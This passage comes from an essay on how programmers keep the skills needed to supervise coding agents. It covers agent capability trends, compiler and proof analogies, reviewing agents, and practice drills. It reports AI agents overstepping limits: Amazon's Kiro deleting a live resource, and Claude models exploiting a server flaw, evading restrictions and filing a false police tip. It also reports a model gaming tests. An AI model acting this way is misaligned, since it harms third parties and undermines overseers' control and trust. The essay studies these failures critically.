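Amazon blamed user error. It said somebody had misconfigured a role, meaning a set of permissions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing commands. It called the interruption brief but didn't give its length. It said no customer had asked about the interruption, but didn't say who noticed it.

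The two accounts are compatible. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant's mistake* (2026) explains that Kiro normally needed two people's approval for such changes, but had inherited its operator's higher permissions. Those permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent carried it out. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have done the same, although most engineers would hesitate to delete something customers were using. Amazon has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

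The mistake Amazon describes was in setting up the agent's access, which is a supervisor's job and has little to do with writing code. The Decoder, citing the newspaper's report, quotes an unnamed AWS employee as saying that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention" and that the outages were "entirely foreseeable". This suggests that the engineers checked the agent's work too little. If lost skill played a part, it was more likely during the recovery, but neither Amazon nor the employee explained why that took 13 hours.

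The newspaper later linked AI-written code to several outages of Amazon's shopping site. Amazon denied this in March 2026. It said only one of the recent incidents had involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon didn't say how long that outage lasted or who discovered the error.

An engineer who knew the system well might have recognised the advice as wrong, but could also have read the outdated page directly and made the same mistake. This is the one Amazon incident in which human knowledge may have mattered, and Amazon's account is too short to show whether it did.

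### Anthropic, July to October 2026

On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. They exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Most of this happened during tests rather than programming jobs, but it involved the same kind of unattended agent.

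The sensitive form belonged to the Philadelphia police. On July 18, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which described an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model filled in the tip form with the words "I may have information regarding this case". The model added that it had seen someone matching the description, although the page did not describe a culprit.

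Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that nobody noticed the tip for 72 days. Anthropic discovered it on September 28 and told the police nine days later, on October 7. The police, who had been unaware of the tip, found it marked as spam in the website's records. It had never reached the officers who check tips. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

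Little needed repairing, but only because of the spam marking. Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible, added a validation step, and switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that most of the cases came to light in a review of transcripts that began in July with cybersecurity tests and later widened to other runs. Anthropic didn't publish how many transcripts it had reviewed or how many incidents it had found, so outsiders can't estimate how many it missed.

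Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. This undermines the best protection programmers have under Bainbridge's test, because being able to stop with little loss helps only if the agent stops. Anthropic is changing Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely.

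The false police tip about a murder went unnoticed for 72 days because nobody was looking, not because anyone had lost programming skill. Anyone who read the transcript would have recognised the report as false, even without practice at writing code. Better instructions might have prevented the tip.

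## Will more capable agents make the supervisor's skill unnecessary?

Losing a skill does no harm if nobody will need it again. Few people who own a calculator can still work out a square root on paper, and they rarely miss it. If coding agents become reliable enough, programmers might likewise lose the ability to diagnose and repair code by hand without missing it.

Some people who expect the supervisor's skill to become unnecessary compare agents to compilers, whose output hardly anyone reads. Others argue that other agents will do the checking, or that human skill will shift to specification and design. How soon any of this could happen depends partly on what agents can already do.

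### How much agents can do alone in late 2026

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures agents by their *time horizon*. METR times skilled people on software tasks, then fits a curve to how often an agent succeeds at tasks of each length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task the agent can manage, rather than how long the agent can run.

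Horizons have grown faster than some specialists expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January, when the best horizon was about five hours, that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later it was about 12. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents new METR results that include longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase in a year.

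The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% whatever the method. But plausible errors in the human completion times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

A week-long horizon also means failing half the time at week-long tasks. A curve of the kind METR uses has the form

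p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person would need, h is the 50% horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that h is 40 hours and b is 1. The agent then succeeds 80% of the time at ten-hour tasks, but 99% of the time only at tasks of about 24 minutes. The value of b is an illustration, and METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks. Still, a supervisor who wants to stop checking cares about the 99% figure and not the 50% one.

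Agents do worse on the work that employees give them. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that in October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Results also vary with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a finished model.

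Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the horizon measured inside OpenAI and 41 times the one measured inside Google. Part of the gap must come from differences in the tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained, a newcomer can follow the instructions, and a program can score the results, whereas an employee's request may be vague, depend on years of context or be impossible. Supervisors work with requests like those employees make, so the lower figures are a better guide to how often they will have to step in.

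In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Is an agent like a compiler?

Before compilers existed, programmers wrote the computer's own instructions by hand. Most programmers today couldn't, and their employers don't mind. The whole occupation lost this skill with little damage because the need for it nearly disappeared. The developer who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that good tests make reading code unnecessary saw agents in much the same way.

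Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, defend a limited version of the comparison. FORTRAN replaced much handwritten machine code in the 1950s. Checking every generated instruction became impractical, so computer scientists found other ways to establish that compilers worked. McCarthy and Painter proved a compiler for arithmetic expressions correct in 1967, and Holberton and Parker published standard test programs for FORTRAN in 1973. In 1998, Pnueli and colleagues described how to validate each translation separately instead of the whole compiler. In 2009, Leroy described a realistic compiler with a proof of its correctness. Ferris and Bonilla conclude that when people can no longer inspect the output directly, assurance "may need to move elsewhere".

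They also state the main objection, that a compiler translates a precise language by fixed rules, while an agent has to guess what its instructions leave out. In the online shop, a compiler that receives `order.subtotal >= 50` will always compare the price before discounts with 50. An agent told to give free delivery on "orders of $50 or more" has to decide whether that means the price before or after discounts, and may do so without telling anyone.

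Programmers who ignore a compiler's output still have the source code, which specifies exactly what the program will do. If they also ignore an agent's code, they have only a prompt, which several different programs could satisfy.

Trust in compilers also grew because many people used the same one. If a compiler translates an expression wrongly, it does so for everyone who writes that expression, so somebody is likely to notice, and one repair fixes it for all of them. An agent, however, may misread `subtotal` once, in one company's code, and never make quite the same mistake again.

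Tests can specify some of what a prompt leaves out, but passing them is weaker evidence of correctness for an agent's code than for a compiler. A published standard defines what a compiler must do, but someone has to decide what each new program should do and then think of the test cases. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that tests scale poorly in practice and may not suit the user's expertise. Agents can also pass tests by exploiting flaws in them, and METR (2026) caught the model GPT-5.6 Sol doing this more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup.

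The comparison therefore works best when an instruction leaves little to guess. If the task is to translate a program into another language without changing its behaviour, for example, the old program serves as the precise specification.

### Code that comes with a proof

A mathematical proof is a stronger reason to leave code unread. A programmer or an agent states in a formal language what the code must do, then writes a proof that the code does this for every possible input. A small program called a proof checker goes through each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow, no matter who wrote the proof or how long it is.

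For the shop, the specification might be

for every order: delivery = 0 if and only if total ≥ 50

where `total` is the price after discounts. The agent's faulty code has no valid proof, because it breaks this rule for some discounted orders. Nobody has to think of testing a discounted order. This is a great advantage over ordinary tests, since thinking of the right case was exactly what most people failed to do in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

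But if the specification says `subtotal` instead of `total`, the faulty code still has a valid proof. Somebody who knows the shop has to read that line and recognise the mistake. They must also check that the specification leaves out nothing important, because a program could charge correctly for delivery and also send the customer's address to a stranger. The proof also depends on assumptions, for example that the `total` field contains the discounted price, or that the server is running the code that was proved correct.

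Mathematicians face a similar division of work. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's large release of mathematical results in October included formal versions of many of the proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A proof checker rejects an argument broken by a wrong sign, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

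Proofs have been rare in ordinary software because they took experts so long to write. Agents that write proofs could change that, at least for code that handles payments, permissions or encryption. Proofs will help less with requirements that nobody can state exactly, such as Ferris and Bonilla's example of "a pretty website".

### Agents that check other agents

If people can't keep up with agents' code, other agents could review it, diagnose faults and repair them. This is already happening at OpenAI. Teams there held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but the company's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that attendance fell during the year as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

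Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, expects checking code to be automated as thoroughly as writing it was. The paper is about freelancers and uses translation as its precedent. As machine translation improved, many translators moved from writing texts to correcting a machine's drafts, called post-editing, which pays less than translating from scratch. Rajpal argues that freelance programmers are similarly moving from writing code to repairing it. They now spend the hours that once built their skill on removing a machine's errors, and clients treat this as work almost anyone can do. Rajpal expects agents to take over the corrections too as models improve, by which time the freelancers will have lost their old skill without gaining a new one.

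Rajpal calls this a trap for the worker, but an employer could see the same prediction as good news, since a company doesn't need people who can correct code if agents correct it better. The translation case supports the prediction that workers will move into correcting machine output more firmly than the prediction that they will then be replaced. Post-editing went from marginal to central, and translators still do it. Rajpal's account of today's freelancers also draws on interviews that were not yet published, and the claim that they will be replaced is a forecast.

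Bainbridge's question about alarms also applies to agents that review code, because somebody has to notice when they stop working. Ferris and Bonilla describe a case in which such agents repeatedly stopped working. A woman without formal training in software used agents to build and run a platform for a healthcare practice that handled scheduling and payroll and helped with clinical notes. One agent wrote the code, and others that had not seen its conversation reviewed each change and sometimes audited the whole system.

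Several of the checks failed without alerting anyone. Monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running. A report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If 100 checks should run, 90 do and 88 pass, a report like that shows a pass rate of 98% when the true figure is 88%. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long job as a failure, and its repeated attempts to repair the job disrupted the service.

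The operator learned to test a check by deliberately recreating a fault and seeing whether the check caught it. This required her to doubt the check, but not to write code. Ferris and Bonilla studied one person and one platform, so the case shows how reviewing agents can fail but not how often.

The reviewers in that case also came from the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have had the same blind spots. The share of faults that two reviewers both miss is

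share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses

If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% of faults get past both. But if the second misses three-quarters of what the first missed, 15% get through, and the second review adds very little. Adding more reviewers of the same kind won't help much with a requirement that they all misread. The operator consulted models from several companies for difficult decisions, which may reduce the overlap in their mistakes.

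*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people have to supervise agents while the agents work, because reviewing outputs can't reliably catch errors and nobody can list all the sequences of actions in which an agent might fail. The point about reviewing outputs is fair, especially for actions that leave no trace in the finished code. But live supervision relies on people noticing rare events in real time, which they do badly, while an automatic reviewer at least doesn't lose attention through boredom.

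### Can people learn design without writing code?

The third argument is that programmers will lose some skills but not the important ones, because they can concentrate on design, as Katelyn Lesse's team at Anthropic already does. On this view, programmers are becoming more like architects, who don't need to lay bricks. OpenAI says that people there still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to pause or release a system.

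But most of today's designers learned to program first. It is much less clear that someone could become as good at design by directing agents from the start.

The healthcare operator is the best evidence that people can get quite far without being experienced engineers. She specified and released a working system that she couldn't have built alone. Ferris and Bonilla compared her accumulated checks with four outside security standards that nobody had consulted when creating the checks, which covered 69 of the 84 items (82%). However, the standards may have been in the agents' training data, and having a check for a risk doesn't mean the check works. She could judge whatever she could see, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. The clearest failures were in backups, audits and automatic repairs, where she relied on the software's own reports. An experienced engineer would be more likely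 to ask when somebody last restored a backup.

To learn, people probably need to make a decision, see it go wrong and work out why. Shen and Tamkin's experiment suggests that typing the code is not what matters. Learning design this way usually takes a long time, since a poor choice of structure may cause no trouble for a year. Agents could shorten the wait by letting a beginner build the same system in three ways within a week and try to extend each one. Nobody appears to have tested whether beginners learn design this way.

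People may not keep their advantage in judgement either. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful. But Faisal notes that the best model reached "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. One OpenAI researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last. A programmer who gives up debugging to concentrate on design is probably choosing the safer skill for now, but nobody knows how long it will stay safer.

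### Fewer failures and weaker supervisors

Supervisors can get worse at catching mistakes while fewer mistakes get through. The number of missed failures is

M = N × f × (1 − c)

where N is the number of tasks, f is the share in which the agent fails and c is the share of failures that the supervisor catches. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

| | Tasks | Failure rate | Failures | Share caught | Missed failures |
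|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled supervisor, today's agent | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| Weaker supervisor, better agent | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 30% | 1.4 |
| The same pair with more work | 5,000 | 0.2% | 10 | 30% | 7 |

In the second row, the supervisor has lost most of their ability to catch mistakes, but the company is still better off. Even a supervisor who caught nothing would let only two failures through. In the third row, the company uses the better agent for five times as much work, and the supervisor misses more failures than originally, although the rate per task is about a third of what it was.

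In general, a change from situation 1 to situation 2 reduces missed failures only if

(N₂ ÷ N₁) × (f₂ ÷ f₁) × ((1 − c₂) ÷ (1 − c₁)) < 1

Here the failure rate falls to a tenth and the share missed rises from 20% to 70%, so missed failures per task fall to 35% of their earlier rate. The total stays below the original four as long as the company assigns fewer than about 2,860 tasks. Companies could easily exceed that if their output grows anything like Anthropic's.

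By the same formula, a supervisor who still caught 80% of failures would miss 0.4 in the second row and two in the third, so the decline in skill adds one missed failure in 1,000 tasks and five in 5,000. With the original failure rate, the same decline would have added ten. Better agents therefore make each supervisor's skill less valuable per task, which qualifies Bainbridge's conclusion that the most successful automation may need the most training. Paying for that training makes sense only if the few remaining failures are expensive or there is a very large amount of work.

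The formula counts all failures equally, but the remaining ones may well do more damage, because better agents will presumably stop making the easy mistakes first. If each of the 1.4 missed failures in the second row did three times as much damage as each of the original four, the company would be slightly worse off than before.

A company also has to know f and c before it can rely on this calculation. A failure that nobody notices lowers the measured failure rate and makes the supervisor look better, so somebody has to examine a sample of accepted changes properly. That requires the skill the company hoped to do without, but it would need far fewer people with that skill than it has supervisors, just as the software industry needs only a few specialists who can read a compiler's output.

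### Who is responsible in the meantime?

The risky period is when agents fail too rarely to keep their supervisors in practice but still need supervision. If METR's trend continues, this period could be short for tasks whose results a program can check. It will probably last longer for work that depends on judgement or unwritten knowledge. Individual programmers may lose out even if the transition goes well for their employers, because better agents in 2030 would come too late for someone whose skills fade in 2027.

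During this period, people and companies remain responsible for what agents do. A court can't fine an agent, and an employer can't discipline one. Contracts and local law determine how responsibility is divided among the programmer, the employer, the client and the agent's supplier. The healthcare operator kept formal authority. Agents could propose code, findings and lessons, but nothing reached the live system without her approval, and the agents had no access to real patient data. US health-privacy rules applied to the platform even though agents had written it.

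Responsibility is less clear when several people handle the work. Rajpal asks who should be accountable when a freelancer repairs a client's AI-generated work and the client then delivers it as its own. The freelancer may be the only person who has read the code, but is poorly paid to read it and may have no say in whether it is released.

Approval from a responsible person reassures customers only if that person can judge what they are approving. Airline pilots have to pass regular flying tests to keep their jobs, but most programmers who approve agents' code don't have to pass any test.

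## Would regular practice without agents keep programmers ready?

Pilots have to stay in practice to pass their tests. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators also stay in practice, by taking hands-on control for a short period in each shift. If managers found that idea "laughable", she wrote, they had to provide practice on a simulator instead. Programmers could likewise do some of their work without an agent. Their equivalent of a simulator could be an exercise on a program or system that no customer depends on.

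Either kind of practice takes time away from other work, so how often a team needs it depends partly on how quickly skills fade.

### How fast unused skills fade

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis, combines 457 reports on people who learned a skill, went without using it and then took a test. On average, their accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations a month and their speed by 0.06. They lost half their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months.

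The expected loss of accuracy after t months is therefore roughly

loss = 0.08 × t

or 0.48 standard deviations after six months. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was exactly average at the end of training would by then perform at a level that about 68% of the group had originally exceeded. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, reports the same monthly rates and estimates that the gains from training disappear completely after one to two and a half years.

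These figures apply only loosely to programmers. Tatel counted a skill only if it had a physical part, such as steering a drone or inserting a breathing tube, and finding a bug is nearly all thinking. People had also learned many of the skills in short courses. In one study Tatel cites, only 5% of medical students could pass a first-aid test two years after qualifying in first aid. A programmer with 15 years' experience has practised far more than that, and still reads code while supervising agents. Tatel found signs that even occasional use changes the rate of decline. But the pilots in Casner's study had more trouble with thinking skills than with hand-flying. Six months is a reasonable guess at when to check whether a skill needs refreshing.

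The need for regular practice also depends on how quickly people can relearn a skill. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) starts from a theory that people who stop using a skill still have it but find it harder to retrieve. If that is right, a rusty programmer should recover much faster than a beginner learns. Programmers working on unreleased code could then refresh a skill when they needed it, and regular practice would matter mainly for emergencies.

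### Half an hour of practice in a simulated plant

Frank and Kluge tested refreshers on 240 engineering students in three experiments. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated wastewater plant, which took at least 13 steps, such as opening valves and waiting for tanks to fill. A week later, most of them had a refresher of about 30 minutes. One group started the plant four times and could use the manual. Another started it once, as a test. A third did written exercises, such as putting the steps in order, without running the plant. The rest had no refresher. In the third week, everyone started the plant again without help.

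The table shows their mistakes as a share of all possible mistakes. The procedure had a fixed order in one experiment, depended on temperatures in another, and required two sequences at once in the last.

| Refresher | Fixed order | Depends on conditions | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four practice runs with the manual | 26% | 35% | 35% |
| One test run | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Written exercises | 42% | 60% | 43% |
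| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Practice cut mistakes roughly in half. Without it, performance declined quickly, even though the students who had no refresher in the fixed-order experiment had made only 11% of the possible mistakes at the end of training.

The practice group did better than the single-test group by a statistically significant margin only when the steps depended on conditions. The practice group also had four attempts instead of one, so the result may just mean that more practice helps more. But carrying out the procedure does seem to matter. In earlier experiments, published in 2014, Kluge and Frank found that people who carried it out as a refresher kept the skill better than people who only answered questions about it.

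Software teams can easily arrange similar practice. Restoring a database from a backup or returning a service to its previous release is also a fixed procedure that a team rarely needs. These experiments suggest that the team should occasionally carry it out on a copy instead of rereading the instructions. They provide much less evidence about diagnosis, because the students practised the same start-up that they later had to perform, and nothing unexpected went wrong.

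Other findings conflict on how little practice is enough. A review by Marina Klostermann's team found that even minor refreshers have an effect on complex skills, according to Ruhr University Bochum (2022). Tatel, however, cites research in which simple refreshers often failed to restore soldiers' lost skills.

### What happened when regulators encouraged hand-flying

Airlines have tried Bainbridge's first suggestion on a large scale. A US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), encouraged them to promote hand-flying. The FAA's longer guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), suggests that pilots sometimes fly the whole departure and arrival by hand, and potentially the entire flight. It also suggests that they practise with different parts of the automation switched off. The captain decides when it is safe, based on factors such as weather, traffic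 and tiredness.

The FAA advises airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, without validated scientific evidence for them. It also warns that the standard hand-flown exercises don't reveal pilots' real skill because pilots know them too well. It suggests surprising pilots, for example by having them fly a visual approach from 20 miles out without the flight director, automatic throttle or help from air traffic control.

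Europe's regulator, EASA, is more cautious. In *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), it also encourages practice, but asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots should do it with passengers on board. It advises them to then check their flight data to see whether hand-flying makes flights less precise. Neither regulator's advice is binding, although US rules require some manual flying in simulator training.

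Nobody seems to have followed up the 2013 alert properly. Auditors at the US Department of Transportation reported in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) that the FAA had not determined whether pilots were flying by hand more than before. Two of the nine airlines they visited discouraged hand flying in normal conditions, and only two analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot. A pilot who examined others for the FAA said most of them "turn on the autopilot as soon as they can" during a graded flight, to avoid mistakes.

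Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a more recent survey of just over 20 airlines. Some respondents said pilots avoided hand-flying because they feared a small deviation would show up in the airline's data monitoring. This is a problem for EASA, which wants airlines to use the same kind of data to judge whether practice is safe. Respondents also said many airlines discouraged or banned hand-flying on normal flights.

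The audit and the survey show how hard it is to get people to practise, but neither measured whether the advice made pilots better. The best evidence for the advice is still the comparison in *Flying the Needles*, where recent practice predicted how accurately 126 airline pilots flew. One of the paper's recommendations is to move long-haul pilots onto short-haul flights more often, so that they get more landings. Similarly, programmers on a team that delegates nearly everything to agents could spend some time on a team that does more by hand.

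### What should programmers practise?

An afternoon without an agent is poor practice if the programmer spends most of it typing boilerplate. Anyone who forgets a language's syntax can look it up in seconds, and in the Trio experiment, people who retyped the assistant's code learned no more than people who pasted it. Remembering syntax is probably the skill that experienced programmers can most safely lose.

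Supervisors already practise reading code, as long as they actually read the diffs. Feedback on design is slow, so one exercise that takes little time is for them to write down what they expect a new design to make difficult and, six months later, compare that with what happened.

Diagnosis is the skill most at risk. Agents now find the causes of most failures, so supervisors get less practice at it, but they still need it when an agent is stuck or a service is down. They have the least time to relearn it during an outage. A team with only a few hours a month to work without agents should use them to practice finding faults.

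The best task to do without an agent may be fixing a small, real bug in code that the programmer is responsible for. This gives practice in diagnosis and, unlike an invented exercise, also updates the programmer's knowledge of that code. *Agentic Skill Decay* (Osmani, 2026) advises programmers to form a hypothesis before prompting, try to predict what will fail, and occasionally work through a problem by hand. The advice is sensible, but it rests on one engineer's experience, not on a comparison of programmers who did and didn't follow it.

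Beginners need something different because they have no skill to maintain yet. *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods* (Engelhardt, 2026) describes how a physics course can teach them. Students first write a 15-line program that calculates motion in small time steps, and watch it fail when the steps are too large. They must rewrite it in a quiz without AI before they move on to ready-made tools and later to agents. The aim is for students to understand how the method works and fails, not to become fluent programmers. Engelhardt says nobody has tested whether such a short period of hand-coding is enough.

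### Drills for rare failures

Bainbridge thought a very primitive simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and that operators needed an accurate one only to learn fast, precise reactions. Pictures of a control panel were enough to teach operators to recognise faults that were visible once the readings had settled. To recognise a fault from the way readings changed over time, they needed a simulator that showed those changes.

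The same distinction is useful in software. A team can practise on the delivery bug in the online shop with only the code and a few orders. To practise on a service that slows down over 20 minutes and then stops responding, people need a running system with changing measurements.

Software teams already have techniques that can serve as Bainbridge's simulator. In a *chaos experiment*, engineers break part of a system, for example by switching off a server, to see how the rest is affected. In a *game day*, a team responds to a staged failure as if it were real. Companies often run these exercises to test the system, but engineers also gain experience handling failures.

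A team can run a drill on the live service or on a copy. A copy is much cheaper than a flight simulator and can run the same code, but it has no real customers, so the Microsoft bug that appeared only under a certain kind of load might never have shown up there. A live drill is more realistic, but a mistake could cause the outage that the team is practising for. It makes sense to start with a copy and use the live service only for failures that the team can reverse within seconds.

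A simulator can't include a fault that nobody has imagined, and even when designers can predict a fault, they may not know how the system would behave. Bainbridge concluded that training should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. The trainer can choose an event that the trainee has never seen, so the trainee has to reason from what they know. Written procedures can't replace this reasoning because they never cover every case. Bainbridge found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence.

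A 2013 NASA study, which the US auditors cite, supports her concern. Pilots faced emergencies both in the predictable form common in airline training and in a less predictable form closer to a real flight. The researchers concluded that the responses pilots practised in training might not carry over well to real events.

For programmers, the general strategies include asking what changed recently, restoring service before looking for the cause, changing one thing at a time, and halving the range of possible causes with each test. The team should not know before a drill which part of the system will fail, and the fault should be different each time, because a team that practises the same database failure every quarter will get good at handling that failure rather than at using the general strategies.

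### Exercises with planted bugs

Drills are good practice for outages, but they take a lot of preparation. Planting a bug in a small program is easier. Engelhardt gives students a simulation with a subtle mistake, such as a force with the wrong sign or a time step ten times too long, and grades their diagnosis. Engelhardt suggests that real sessions with agents are now the best source of such mistakes. A software team could build its own collection by saving the faulty changes its agents make.

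Engelhardt has set quizzes like this for years but reports no controlled test of whether they improve later work. Engelhardt also says the field has no controlled studies of students learning computational physics through agents. The planted-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closer to testing whether practice helps, since participants did better after feedback on the first round, but it doesn't show that the improvement would last or carry over to larger programs.

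Secretly planting bugs in real changes to keep reviewers alert would be riskier. Bainbridge warned that making a computer fail more often on purpose would teach operators not to trust it. A planted bug might also reach customers. An announced exercise avoids both problems, but participants know there is something to find, so it trains diagnosis better than vigilance. Including some programs with no bug would help a little, because participants would also have to decide when to stop looking.

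### Agents that teach while they work

Programmers might need less separate practice time if agents made them think during normal work. In July 2026, Mehra, Suri and colleagues proposed a system for this in *Agents That Teach*. They want to restore *incidental learning*, or what programmers used to pick up while searching for answers and comparing solutions.

Their prototype, SHIELD, runs alongside Claude Code. In their example, a developer asks the agent to fix how a payment system resends failed messages. The agent makes the system wait longer after each failure and varies the wait slightly at random. It also records why it did this, what else it considered and how confident it was. SHIELD compares the ideas involved with a map of what the developer seems to know. If it detects a likely gap, it adds a question to a list, and the developer can explain the idea in their own words whenever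 they like. If the answer is weak, SHIELD gives a short lesson and another question. It then updates the map with the results.

SHIELD's design follows six principles. Lessons should concern the code at hand, draw on the agent's reasoning, stay out of the developer's way, appear only when worthwhile, suit what the developer already knows, and check that the developer has learned something. Mehra and colleagues report promising feedback from demonstrations inside their company, Accenture, but they had not yet run user studies, so it is not yet known whether SHIELD restores incidental learning.

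Its most doubtful feature is that developers can ignore the questions. Other researchers have proposed making learners engage with a problem before they can see or accept an AI's code. Developers would find this harder to ignore, but they could resent it more and still get around it. In 2025, Engelhardt gave about 15 students a tutor that asked questions instead of giving answers. It seemed to work very well for students who wanted to learn, but the others could open an ordinary chatbot in another tab. Engelhardt has no systematic data on this because only one student answered the survey.

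Explaining code is also different from repairing it. A system like SHIELD could plausibly help people learn new ideas, since hints or conceptual questions preserved learning in earlier experiments. But a programmer who has answered 50 questions about retry rules may still be slow to find out why a payment service is down.

### An illustrative programme for a team of eight

The programme below is an untested example for a hypothetical team of eight experienced programmers who run a service with customers and use agents for nearly all their coding. It concentrates on diagnosis, uses real work where possible, and includes the procedures that the team must not forget.

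| Activity | Frequency | Hours per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a fault in a program without AI; some programs have none | One hour a month | 12 |
| Handle an unannounced type of failure on a copy of the service, including a restore from backup | Three hours a quarter | 12 |
| Diagnose and fix a small real bug without AI | Two hours a month | 24 |

The exercises and drills produce nothing that the team can release, so they cost all of their 24 hours. The real bug fixes cost less, because the team needed them anyway. If an agent would have made a programmer k times as fast, doing h hours of work by hand costs

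extra time = h × (1 − 1 ÷ k)

With h fixed at 24 hours, that is 12 hours a year if k is 2 and 21.6 hours if k is 10. It can't exceed 24 hours, however good agents become.

At k = 2, the programme takes each person 36 hours a year, or about 2% of their working time. For eight people at $100 an hour, that is $28,800, plus the time someone spends preparing the exercises. If an outage costs the company $2,000 an hour, as in the online shop, practice would have to prevent more than 14 hours of outage a year to pay for itself. That is a lot for a small shop, which might do better with only quarterly restore drills. If an outage costs $50,000 an hour, preventing 35 minutes of outage a year is enough.

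The calculation leaves out the bugs that a better-practised reviewer might catch before release. It also assumes that practice works, which is the least certain part. A company with many teams could test this assumption by starting the programme in a randomly chosen half of them. If the other teams did just as well on a diagnosis test a year later, the company could end the programme.

### Would people keep it up?

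A manager who cancels a drill gets three hours of work back from everyone that day, but any loss of skill may not show for a year. Teams under pressure to release quickly will probably drop practice first, and Osmani mentions this pressure as a reason people don't ask their agents to teach them.

Programmers may not insist on regular practice either, since many developers in METR's study avoided working without AI even when they were paid. Skipping one hour makes little difference, but programmers who skip every time get no practice. Some people enjoy working by hand, like the operators who switched their plant to manual at night, but the people who volunteer may not be the ones who most need practice. One respondent in the survey that Halldale describes said less experienced pilots hand-fly less than experienced ones.

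Managers could remove some of these obstacles by scheduling practice during paid hours and excluding that time when they measure individual output. They could also keep exercise scores out of performance reviews, so that programmers have less reason to copy answers from an agent.

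## How can agents and workflows be designed for a supervisor who must step in?

Changing the agent, or the steps a team follows when using it, affects every programmer, including those who are tired or out of practice, whereas practice helps only those who do it. Bainbridge advised designers as well as trainers, and most of her advice is easy to apply to software.

| Advice from 1983 | What it could mean for a coding agent |
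|---|---|
| Automatic systems should fail obviously | The agent reports every error it worked around, and a check that returns no result counts as a failure |
| Alarms should watch for rare events, with "alarms on alarms" if necessary | Automatic checks run on every change, and a separate program confirms that they ran |
| Where stopping is simple and cheap, the system should stop itself | The agent stops after a few failed attempts, or when it lacks access, instead of looking for a way round |
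| If a person must check the machine's decisions, it should make them by methods and at a rate the person can follow | The agent works in small steps, follows the project's usual conventions and records what it tried |

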